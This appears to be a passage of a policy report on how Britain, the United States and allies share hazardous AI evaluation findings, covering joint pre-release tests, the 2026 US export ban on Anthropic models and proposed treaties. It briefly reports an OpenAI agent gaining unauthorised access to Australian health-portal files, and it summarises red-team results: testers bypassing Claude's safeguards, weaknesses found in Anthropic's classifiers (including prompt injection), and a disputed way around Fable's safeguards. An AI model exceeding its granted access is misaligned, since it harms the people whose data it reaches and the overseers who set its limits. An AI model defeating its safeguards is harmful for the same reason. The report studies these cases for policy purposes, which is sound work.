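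In the summer of 2025, the US Director of National Intelligence reportedly barred agencies from sharing intelligence about the Russia–Ukraine peace negotiations with foreign partners, including the other four Five Eyes members. That autumn, Britain reportedly stopped supplying some intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because officials thought American strikes on the boats were illegal. Both press accounts relied on unnamed officials, and US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the second false, so they are weaker evidence than the New Zealand case.

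If the reports are right, the three cases have different causes. The United States punished New Zealand over a policy that had little to do with intelligence, and kept the negotiations to itself because it was pursuing its own diplomacy. Britain held back because of what its ally might do with the information, and this could easily happen with AI. A report of a working attack on a control unit could help people defend waterworks, but a military agency could also use the attack as a weapon. If AISI sent such a finding to NSA, it would want to know whether the Americans planned to have the flaw repaired or keep it for later use. The third-party rule would not help, because NSA could use the flaw itself without passing the report to anyone.

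### The 2026 warning about AI

On 22 June 2026 the five countries' cyber security agencies issued a joint warning about advanced AI. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that the leading models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies advised organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, tighten access and prepare for breaches. Muncaster's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (2026) describes the statement as a rare call to action.

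Six senior officials, two of them American, signed the statement, so the partnership can agree on a public judgement about AI. It could probably also agree on a tearline for a particular finding. But the statement is poor evidence that the five countries exchange test results, because it names no model, gives no scores and describes no evaluations. Its closest reference is to the partners sharing "cyber threat information", which usually covers attackers, their tools and the flaws they exploit. That could include test results, but the agencies could also have based the whole warning on what AI companies had already published.

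The Five Eyes members may not have had the same access to the models. According to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, which relays reporting by the Guardian, the statement came shortly after the Trump administration blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American intelligence agencies had received early access to both, so they may have known much more about these models than some of the agencies that signed the statement.

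### Which rules would suit AI findings

The most useful rule to copy is the open reservation. CAISI and AISI could send each other all hazardous findings by default and say when they were withholding one. A notice might read: "We have withheld one result about attacks on industrial control systems. It concerns an unreleased model, and we think it is serious." The notice would reveal very little, but the ally could then ask questions, check its own systems or raise the matter with ministers.

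The rule on methods needs more adjustment. The 1945 negotiators made methods easier to withhold than products, and NSA (1945) records that they compared three proposals before settling this. An ally can use a decoded message without knowing how codebreakers decoded it, but an AI test score is much less useful without the method. Testers should therefore have to send enough of the method with each result for the ally to judge the score, even if they withhold the exact tasks.

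Removing the source works less well for AI findings than for intercepts. The dangerous secret in an intercept is often how the agency got the information, in which case officials can share the content once that is removed. Deleting Heron's name and every mention of the mock waterworks from a hazardous AI finding would still leave a software flaw that a criminal could use. A safe version would need to leave out the attack and keep the repair, if one exists. Until a repair exists, officials could probably tell the public only which unit to disconnect.

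Two of the old security rules would do harm if copied unchanged into an AI agreement. One is the duty of silence, which never expires under the 1946 regulations. Even after a newspaper publishes an intelligence secret, officials must stay silent until they are officially told they can speak. The agencies had a good reason for this, since the enemy would learn from a confirmation that the story was true. But once an independent researcher has published the flaw that Heron found, silence mainly keeps defenders from getting advice. An AI agreement should let each government discuss whatever is already public, as long as it doesn't reveal what its ally knew or when.

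The other is the preference for protecting a source over acting on what it reveals. An interception may produce intelligence for years if nobody notices it, but a flaw needs to be repaired sooner than that. The manufacturer should hear about a flaw within a fixed period, perhaps a few days, unless both governments agree to wait. This would also make it harder for either government to keep a flaw for its own attacks.

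The third-party rule would obstruct this if it applied in its 1956 form. If a German company made the control unit, it would count as a third party, and AISI could not warn it about an American finding until Washington agreed. Another clause forbids giving intelligence to anyone who will exploit it commercially, unless the other government consents. That clause is worth keeping for most findings, because a detailed report on an American model's weaknesses would be valuable to its competitors, and Inglis's worry about British companies would apply to British AI developers too. Both rules should have an exception for repairing a dangerous flaw.

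The officials who revised UKUSA in 1956 also separated policy from technical work. The supervisory boards kept control of the main principles, while the directors of NSA and GCHQ settled technical matters through letters and signals. They agreed not to "over-formalise" these exchanges. AI testers would need similar freedom, because the tasks and tools they use can change several times a year. They would also need to settle who owns the results of joint tests. US State Department records show that in 1950 the American and British chiefs of staff extended their safeguards for exchanged secrets to information the two countries developed jointly with a third. If AISI and CAISI ran a test with Canadian colleagues, they would need a similar rule, or each country might think it was free to share the result.

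### When the originator is a company

Originator control is fairly simple when the originator is an intelligence agency. When NSA intercepts a foreign navy's messages, it doesn't ask the navy for permission to share them. The originator of an AI finding is much less clear. Suppose AISI tests Heron before its release. The developer supplies the model and perhaps some confidential details about how it works. AISI builds the mock waterworks and writes the report, which describes a flaw in a third organisation's software.

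If the developer counted as the originator of the whole report, it could stop AISI from telling CAISI about a dangerous result. It might have a legitimate reason, such as fear that its technical secrets would leak, or it might only want to avoid delaying the release. But the third-party rule is an agreement between governments, so it would not bind the developer. The company could describe the same result to a customer in Singapore or publish it in a blog post while British and American officials were still asking each other for permission to share it.

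Treating AISI as the only originator could solve this, but a company that lost control of its confidential information might offer AISI less of it next time.

A better arrangement would divide control of the report. The developer would control the model and confidential details about how it was built, and AISI would control its own tests and conclusions. Before testing began, the two could agree which allied bodies would receive the conclusions automatically, much as a release marking lists permitted recipients. They could also agree that AISI could share a finding of a working attack on something like a water or power system without the developer's consent. AISI then wouldn't have to negotiate with the company after finding something alarming, when it would have the strongest reasons to refuse. Where testing is voluntary, though, a developer could reject these terms, and AISI would have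 to choose between a test whose results it couldn't share and no early test.

This problem mostly doesn't arise with open-weight models, because AISI and CAISI can test them without confidential help from the developer. Both bodies are then free to share their conclusions, though testers in a country outside Five Eyes could reach the same ones.

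## What the AI institutes have agreed to share since 2024

In the 2024 memorandum, Britain and the United States made the exchange of information between their AI institutes subject to "national laws and regulations, and contracts". A company that gives one institute access to a model can therefore use its contract to keep the results from the other.

### The published terms

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024. The public has only a summary, which the UK government released the next day. It lists five plans for the institutes:

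- develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and procedures
- carry out at least one joint test of a "publicly accessible model"
- do technical research on AI safety together
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information "across the breadth of their activities", within the legal and contractual limits

The last item is about as broad as the sharing default in the UKUSA agreement, but much weaker, because the institutes only "intend" to share. If AISI withheld an alarming result, American officials couldn't show that Britain had broken a promise. An agency that withholds a method under UKUSA must at least describe what is missing, but the summary contains no such rule. It also leaves out how the institutes would protect secret material and whether one could pass the other's findings to a third country. The full text may cover these points.

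The plan for a joint test is more specific, but it concerns a model that anyone could already use, so outsiders with enough skill could have reproduced many of the results.

Officials sounded more ambitious when they announced the partnership. In the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, they promised to share "vital information about the capabilities and risks" of AI models. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds that the institutes would "share model access". Neither the summary nor the statement Donelan made two weeks later (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024) mentions access. AISI may have been describing joint testing loosely. Even a firm promise of access would have depended on the developers, because the institutes didn't own the models.

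### How a contract can stop a finding

Suppose AISI tests Heron, the invented model from the earlier examples, before its release. A typical confidentiality agreement would define what is confidential, limit how AISI may use it and list who may see it. If the definition covers only how Heron works, AISI can tell CAISI that the model took over a mock waterworks. If it also covers test results, AISI needs the developer's consent to share even that result.

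The memorandum would not help AISI here. It has the institutes share information "in accordance with" contracts, so a British official who stayed silent would be following it. The contract might also make Heron's existence confidential, in which case AISI could not explain to CAISI why it had become interested in water pumps.

AISI could break the contract in an emergency, and a court might sympathise. But the developer could then refuse to give AISI access to its next model. AISI would have to weigh giving one urgent warning against losing the chance to find later dangers early.

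The simplest solution is for the developer to sign agreements with both institutes and allow them to share information with each other. Something like this probably happened in 2024. The American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The first two joint tests were of those companies' models. In their technical report on the first test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) planned further work "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies".

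This solution works only where the two sets of agreements overlap. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The AI Security Institute lists partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and work with Anthropic and OpenAI, but no announcement about xAI. If the institute has no agreement with xAI, a CAISI finding about an unreleased xAI model would be harder to share than one about an Anthropic model.

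National laws separately limit what the institutes can share. Even if a developer allowed CAISI to tell AISI everything, CAISI would still need authority to release anything that American officials had classified. A finding from a classified test of a private model could therefore need permission from both the developer and American officials, who would have different reasons to refuse.

### The joint tests of late 2024

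The institutes soon tested more than the public model in the memorandum. In the autumn of 2024 they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. They gave Anthropic their first findings before the release and published a report on 19 November. A similar report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

For the joint testing, each institute ran its own tests, and the two teams worked together on the methods and on interpreting the results. For many tasks they gave the model a command line, a programming tool and other software, then let it work step by step. Staff first tried the model on practice tasks and fixed problems in the instructions or equipment before running the full set.

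The reports show why an ally needs more than a score. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, by US AISI and UK AISI, gives two sets of cyber results. In the American tests, the new model solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges and the best older model solved 35%, a difference of one challenge. The British testers used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On the challenges at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, the new model solved 36% and the best older model 29%. Someone who saw only the American score might have concluded that nothing had changed and missed the modest improvement that the British score suggested.

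With o1, the American test showed a larger gain than the British one. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), o1 solved 45% of the American challenges in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best older model. On the British apprentice-level tasks it equalled the best older model, at 46%, and on easier tasks it did worse, with 79% against 90%. The institutes used different tasks, and some groups of tasks were small, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

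The version of o1 they tested also had trouble using tools, a problem the testers partly fixed, and lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. AISI wrote that it couldn't assess the limit of the model's cyber abilities in the time available.

The institutes withheld some of what they found. Both reported that they could get around the Claude safeguards they tested. The American testers used publicly known attacks, while the British also used private ones. The public overview reports the weakness but leaves out the private attacks, so it gives readers no new instructions for exploiting it.

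AISI withheld all its biology findings for both Claude and o1, saying only that it was not publishing them "at this time". The American institute published its own, which came from a public set of questions about laboratory work. Without extra tools, both models scored below human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With tools, Claude beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, and o1 came close.

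These British biology results are the best clue that the institutes may have shared findings confidentially. The two teams discussed how to interpret their results, which would have been awkward if AISI had hidden all its biology work from the Americans. But neither report confirms that American testers saw the biology results, or that the results were dangerous. AISI may have withheld them to protect its test questions.

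The o1 report documents some sharing within the American government. Experts from NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks, read transcripts of the cyber tests. A transcript records what the model tried at each step, so it can contain hazardous details that a score leaves out. These tasks came from public hacking competitions, so the risk was probably small. The same arrangement could give NSA a detailed view of a much more dangerous model. The report describes no similar access for British intelligence.

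### Later work with developers and other countries

The clearest record of testers passing on hazardous findings in confidence comes from their work with companies. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its "Constitutional Classifiers", a system that detects and blocks attempts to get harmful help from a model. Government testers found a range of weaknesses, some before release and some after, including vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a model reads. Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the system.

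A working way around a safeguard is a hazardous finding until the company fixes the weakness, so this was a useful exchange. But the findings went from each government to Anthropic. The company tested with AISI and CAISI under its "respective agreements" with them, and it does not say whether either institute saw the other's discoveries.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is better evidence that the governments were sharing results with each other. UK AISI and CAISI compared the Chinese model with American ones whose system-level safeguards they had switched off, which an ordinary user can't do. On the ExploitBench tasks, which are based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. The strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The institutes must have combined at least some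 of their results to write the assessment, but they then published the main ones, so it doesn't show that they shared findings that stayed secret.

A wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, connects testing bodies from several major economies. In July 2025, the AI Security Institute reported on one of the network's joint exercises. Participants worked on methods for testing AI agents, including tests of whether an agent would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or threaten computer security. At meetings reported in February and July 2026, members discussed good practice and questions they had not yet settled.

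None of this requires the members to exchange hazardous details. But it can make a later exchange easier, because allies that measure models in roughly the same way can better interpret each other's scores. The network could also publicly agree on a method and leave two governments to share a dangerous result privately.

The British government has listed international counterparts among the recipients of AISI's findings, so AISI probably shares some material that it doesn't publish. However, no public account appears to exist of one government giving another a specific hazardous finding through the institutes. This is only weak evidence that such exchanges don't happen, because an exchange that stayed secret would leave no public account either.

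### After the new names

The governments' priorities changed in 2025, when both institutes got new names. According to NIST (2025), CAISI would stay inside NIST and act as industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. The American partner to the memorandum therefore still had a testing team, but the team had new instructions.

In September 2025 the US and UK governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a broader memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. It called for CAISI and AISI to exchange staff and work together more closely, including on understanding the most advanced models. Like the 2024 memorandum, it was not binding. American officials reportedly paused it that December because of trade disputes that had little to do with AI testing.

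The Kimi K3 assessment shows that the testers could still work together. But AISI's publications list includes no joint evaluation of a particular model with the Americans in the 19 months between o1, in December 2024, and Kimi K3. AISI published tests of American models in that time, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but did not present them as joint work with CAISI. The institutes may have cooperated on these privately. Their published joint work moved from unreleased American models to a Chinese one, which was an easier subject because neither government had to worry about its own companies.

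The weakness of a promise that only states what the parties "intend" to do became clearer in 2026. Washington asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release, but had reversed that request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Staff changes may also have made cooperation harder. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's director was out within days of his appointment in April. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then became acting director. Two former officials told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An arrangement with so few written duties depends heavily on colleagues who know each other, so a British tester with something urgent to discuss may now have to work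 out who in Washington can answer.

### Classified testing in the United States

CAISI's agreements with developers make it easier to share information within the American government. In its May 2026 announcement, NIST wrote that the agreements "support information-sharing", and the purposes it gave were to help companies improve their products and to help the government understand AI. It also described the TRAINS Taskforce, whose experts from different agencies give feedback on evaluations and may take part in them. Neither the announcement nor NIST's list of the centre's duties mentions sharing with allied governments, though the contracts themselves could still allow it.

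Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives NSA a larger role. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The terms can include confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.

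Officials may share the assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order doesn't mention allies or forbid officials from telling them, so any sharing with them would depend on other agreements or a separate decision. A classified finding about Heron might reach its developer well before it reached AISI.

NSA could perhaps send a finding to GCHQ, its close partner, through existing Five Eyes channels. That might work better than sending it between the institutes, whose published terms include no procedure for secrets. But the old Five Eyes agreements cover communications intelligence, such as intercepted messages, rather than an American laboratory's test of an American model. Even if GCHQ received the finding, its staff would need permission to give the details to AISI's testers, who would be among the people best able to judge them.

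An ally could also provide a second opinion. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the order because NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it. It argues that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes, and proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. AISI could do some of the same work, much as British nuclear scientists check American ideas about warheads. It would need the test method and, ideally, the model.

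The same order deals with software flaws more directly, through a clearinghouse in which government and industry find and confirm them and organise repairs. If an American manufacturer repaired Heron's flaw and sent the update to all its customers, British waterworks would benefit even if no official in London had read the secret report. They would still be exposed until the update was ready, and the order doesn't provide for warning foreign governments in the meantime.

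### Britain's new pacts with other allies

While American testing was becoming more secretive, Britain made agreements with other allies. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced a memorandum between the two countries' institutes on 25 May 2026. The AI Security Institute also lists a joint statement with Germany, dated 30 June, on jointly developing advanced AI safely and managing its risks. On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership, and on 12 November British and Norwegian ministers signed a statement of intent. The table compares the Australian, Canadian and Norwegian pacts with the US–UK arrangement of 2024.

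| Pact | What the partners plan to share | Plans for joint testing | Named route for sensitive material |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK, April 2024 | Information from all the institutes' work | At least one test of a publicly accessible model | None in the published summary |
| UK–Australia, May 2026 | Information on advanced models; research findings | Joint work on good practice | None in the announcement |
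| UK–Canada, October 2026 | Information on capabilities, risks and test methods | "Exploring" coordinated evaluations | "Appropriate Five Eyes channels" |
| UK–Norway, November 2026 | Good practice; knowledge of capabilities and risks | None specified | None, though cyber agencies would share good practice |

The Canadian pact comes closest to covering the exchange of hazardous findings. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promise to share information better, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They also plan regular exchanges on what advanced models can do and how to test them, much like the visits between nuclear scientists.

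The wording is still vague. "Sensitive reporting" might include an evaluation of Heron, or it might mean intelligence about criminals who use AI. The word "appropriate" lets officials decide case by case which channel to use, if any. Five Eyes channels connect people who have clearances and secure computers, so the Canadian AI Safety Institute would need staff who could receive the material. Otherwise Canada's intelligence agencies might have the finding while the people who understood the test had only a summary.

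Australia is also in Five Eyes, so Britain could use the same channels there. The announcement doesn't mention those channels, but it does mention possible staff exchanges. An Australian tester who spent six months at AISI might learn more about its methods than she could from any report. But she couldn't take home anything she learned that a developer's contract limited to AISI's staff.

The published terms are unclear about how these agreements interact, including whether AISI could pass Canberra a finding that CAISI had given it in confidence. The summary of the 2024 memorandum contains no third-party rule. British officials would probably ask Washington anyway, out of caution or because the document carried a marking. It would be safer to settle the question before an urgent finding arrives, since the institutes may not share the intelligence agencies' habits.

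Norway is the hardest case because it is outside Five Eyes. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers commit only to "explore" cooperation, including exchanging knowledge of advanced systems and sharing good practice on cyber security through Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its Norwegian counterpart, NSM. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and any cooperation depends on each country's laws, policies and resources.

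Even so, Britain could use these contacts to warn Norway about a dangerous flaw. If AISI found the flaw in its own tests of an open-weight model, British officials could decide by themselves what to tell NSM. If they learned of it from an American report, they would probably need Washington's permission, and if they learned of it through a confidential test of an unreleased model, they might need the developer's as well.

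## Who decides which allies may test the models

Britain can share its own findings about an unreleased American model with Canada or Norway only if the developer lets AISI run the model and Washington allows it. Suppose CAISI tells AISI that Heron, the invented model, took over the mock waterworks. If AISI can run Heron too, it can repeat the test, check whether the American testers made the task too easy, or find a second flaw and report it back. Without access to Heron, AISI can only read the report and ask questions, and it has no findings of its own to offer in return.

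In June 2026 the United States restricted foreign access to new models by legal order, and later that year it reportedly asked developers to temporarily withhold new models from AISI.

### The June export ban

On 9 June Anthropic released two closely related models. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking and biology, and Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners. AISI had already tested both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and other testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a single method that unlocked a wide range of its hacking abilities.

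At 5.21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

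The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation meant to keep American goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

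The second authority is a strange basis for excluding British testers, and both authorities depend on treating access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that it is one. Someone who uses Fable over the internet sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department might reply that a rival could train a copy on the model's answers, but the same rules don't restrict showing a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert could, with enough effort, work back from that to the source code. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

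These doubts didn't help AISI at the time, because Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it. The letter counted organisations not incorporated in the United States as foreign nationals, so it covered AISI. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a minister stressed that AISI had tested both models before release, but she didn't say whether it could still use them. Britain and the EU sought exemptions, but *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) cited reports that Washington would turn Britain down.

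The ban also arose from a disputed finding of the kind that allies might want to check. American officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but their letter gave no details. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. It said that the method was simply to ask Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without any trick. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. According to S&P Global, the head of BIS testified to members of Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments.

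AISI could have offered a second opinion. One peer claimed in the Lords that AISI had found ways around the safeguards before launch, including some that might produce instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this. But after 12 June, British testers probably had no lawful way to try the disputed method on Fable.

The Commerce Department relaxed its controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, so a British engineer at an American power company might have had access when AISI didn't. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this reversal as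 part of a pattern of "recurring flip-flopping".

According to Cyber Security News (2026), the June 30 letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on the release of current and future models. The last promise may have mattered most to Britain, because it gave American officials a way to influence later releases without issuing another order.

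### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, again only to approved partners, and AISI wasn't among them. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that similar American organisations did get access and that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

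Named sources support this part of the story. Anthropic wrote that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad. Mint reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access to all American models.

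On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. According to CNA, Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The next day an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that each company declined to comment to one of the two outlets, and that the White House replied to neither.

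Unnamed officials from both governments supported the account, so the request probably happened. Whether the request explains the Mythos 5.1 decision is less certain. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, and Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. Public accounts don't establish whether the request came before 1 September.

The American official also told Politico that testing at home first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's early test of Astra doesn't necessarily contradict this, because American testers may already have finished by then.

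The request does not appear to have had legal force, but refusing it would have been risky. Anthropic had seen in June that the Commerce Department could make it shut down a product within hours. Agreeing was much less risky because Anthropic had no legal duty to give AISI the model.

### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn the request. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for confirmation, according to The Straits Times. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that AISI would be able to test the most powerful models before release. The public evidence for the reversal therefore includes a statement from a named British minister but none from a named American official.

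Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. In the interview, which NDTV Profit carried, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also said he was still "very confident" that AISI could test the latest generation of models. He didn't say whether those models included Mythos 5.1.

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the Telegraph's report that Narayan's lobbying changed American minds. Narayan himself credited a recent summit that brought ministers and technology executives together with King Charles III. Neither account mentions the 2024 memorandum, whose published terms gave AISI no right to the models. Britain regained access through political contacts, and it might have to use them again the next time policy changes.

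Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days from Politico's report of the restriction to its reversal. AISI waited at least 40 days for Mythos 5.1 and may still not have received it.

### Who should test first?

The American official argued that the United States should secure its own systems before sharing a model with partners. If Heron can find flaws in waterworks software, each new group of testers adds another way those flaws could leak, and American operators would like to install repairs first. The June executive order had already moved in this direction with a voluntary preview that RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes as exclusive to the US government.

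The British government answered that the risks "do not stop at national borders". Australia had just reported an example. On 23 September its officials disclosed that an agent from OpenAI, an American company, had gained unauthorised access in June to files on an Australian government health portal. The case could support either side, because it also suggests that these models need tight control before anyone uses them.

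Britain also argues that independent tests add evidence. AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to Narayan's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, though their source is the annual report of AISI's own department. The joint tests of 2024 showed that two teams could get different results from the same model. A weakness that AISI finds but CAISI misses also puts American users at risk.

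The two positions may conflict less over who tests first than over how much time is left before release. If American officials spend three weeks on Heron and the developer then waits another two, AISI can still find a weakness in time for it to be repaired. If the developer launches as soon as the Americans finish, AISI starts testing on the day criminals can start using the model. The delay does less harm with a model like Mythos 5.1, which the public never receives, although British defenders still lose the chance to use it. Narayan said that two government pilots with advanced AI had already identified more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

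### What Britain has to bargain with

AISI's main asset is its skill. The US government gets a second group of experienced testers without paying for them, and developers learn about weaknesses before customers find them. AISI also wrote Inspect, a software tool for running evaluations. Other national institutes and independent testers use it, including some in the United States. But Inspect is open source, so Britain can't withdraw it in a dispute and gains more goodwill than leverage from it.

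The skill also depends on access. A team that spends a year without the newest models will have less experience to offer and a weaker case for being let back in. Britain's nuclear scientists had less of this problem after Congress cut them off in 1946, because they could build and test their own bomb.

Some people want Britain to do something similar with AI. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute he advises, could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions". According to a University of Surrey white paper, competing head-to-head with the United States and China is all but impossible. Even a good British model would only partly solve AISI's problem, since testing it wouldn't reveal what Mythos can do.

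The British government would rather become important to other parts of the AI industry. The minister told the Lords about a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chip, and spoke of "technologies that no one else can do without". If the plan works, Britain could have something to bargain with in a few years.

Access could get tied to other disputes, as New Zealand's intelligence supply did in the 1980s. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global AI standards, and plans to make this the main focus of its G20 presidency. But President Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

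### What a legal right would change

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. On 18 November 2026 a House of Commons committee listed this among ten gaps in Britain's protections, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). A British law could put a duty on developers, while a treaty could restrain the American government. They would help with different problems:

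| What stops AISI | A British law requiring access | A treaty with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A binding American order, as in June | The developer would face conflicting laws | Could exempt AISI in advance |
| An informal American request, as in September | Gives the developer a legal reason to refuse | Could forbid such requests or limit the delay |
| The developer's own choice | Could penalise a refusal | Little effect unless it also bound developers |

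A British law would therefore have helped more in September than in June. Even in September, a law covering only models on sale in Britain might have missed Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. A wider law could apply to any model from a company that does business in the country. Australia seems to be moving towards such a law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan, announced on 10 November, to require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation if they wish to operate there. The Australian government has not yet published a draft law or decided which models it would cover.

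Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. Smith reads the clause as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Britain would find this difficult to enforce against an American company if the company had few British customers to lose, or if the US government ordered it not to comply.

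Compulsion could also make developers less helpful. A company facing a legal demand might provide only the minimum required, rather than a version of its model with weaker safeguards, and send its lawyers to the meetings. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. The Commons committee proposes a separate regulator, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator would enforce the rules and AISI would supply technical evidence. This might keep AISI on better terms with developers, though they would know its findings could lead the regulator to block a release.

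A treaty could start by giving AISI a standing exemption from American export controls. The Commerce Department did something similar in its letter of 26 June, which exempted chosen organisations and their foreign staff. The treaty could also limit how long American officials may test a model alone, perhaps to the 30 days in the executive order, and guarantee AISI some testing time before release. Washington would probably insist on an exception for unreasonable risks, like the one in the 1958 agreement. That would let it withhold the most dangerous models, which are the ones AISI would most want to test. If the treaty also copied the UKUSA rule on notice, Washington would have to tell Britain when it withheld a model.

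## How often secrets leak from inside

A treaty that let AISI test every new American model would mean more people knew what those models can do, and any of those people might leak it. Allied governments have had this problem with other secrets. Klaus Fuchs, Jeffrey Delisle, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira were all authorized to work with secret material and leaked it.

### Four insiders

Fuchs was a German physicist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. In 1941 he joined Tube Alloys, the British atomic bomb project, and by the end of the year had offered its secrets to the Soviet Union, according to *Klaus Fuchs*, a history by MI5, Britain's domestic security service. In 1943 he went to America with the British team on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He developed many of the designs and equations himself and passed them on. Nobody identified him until 1949,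 about eight years after he started. The usual estimate, according to Physics Today, is that he brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two.

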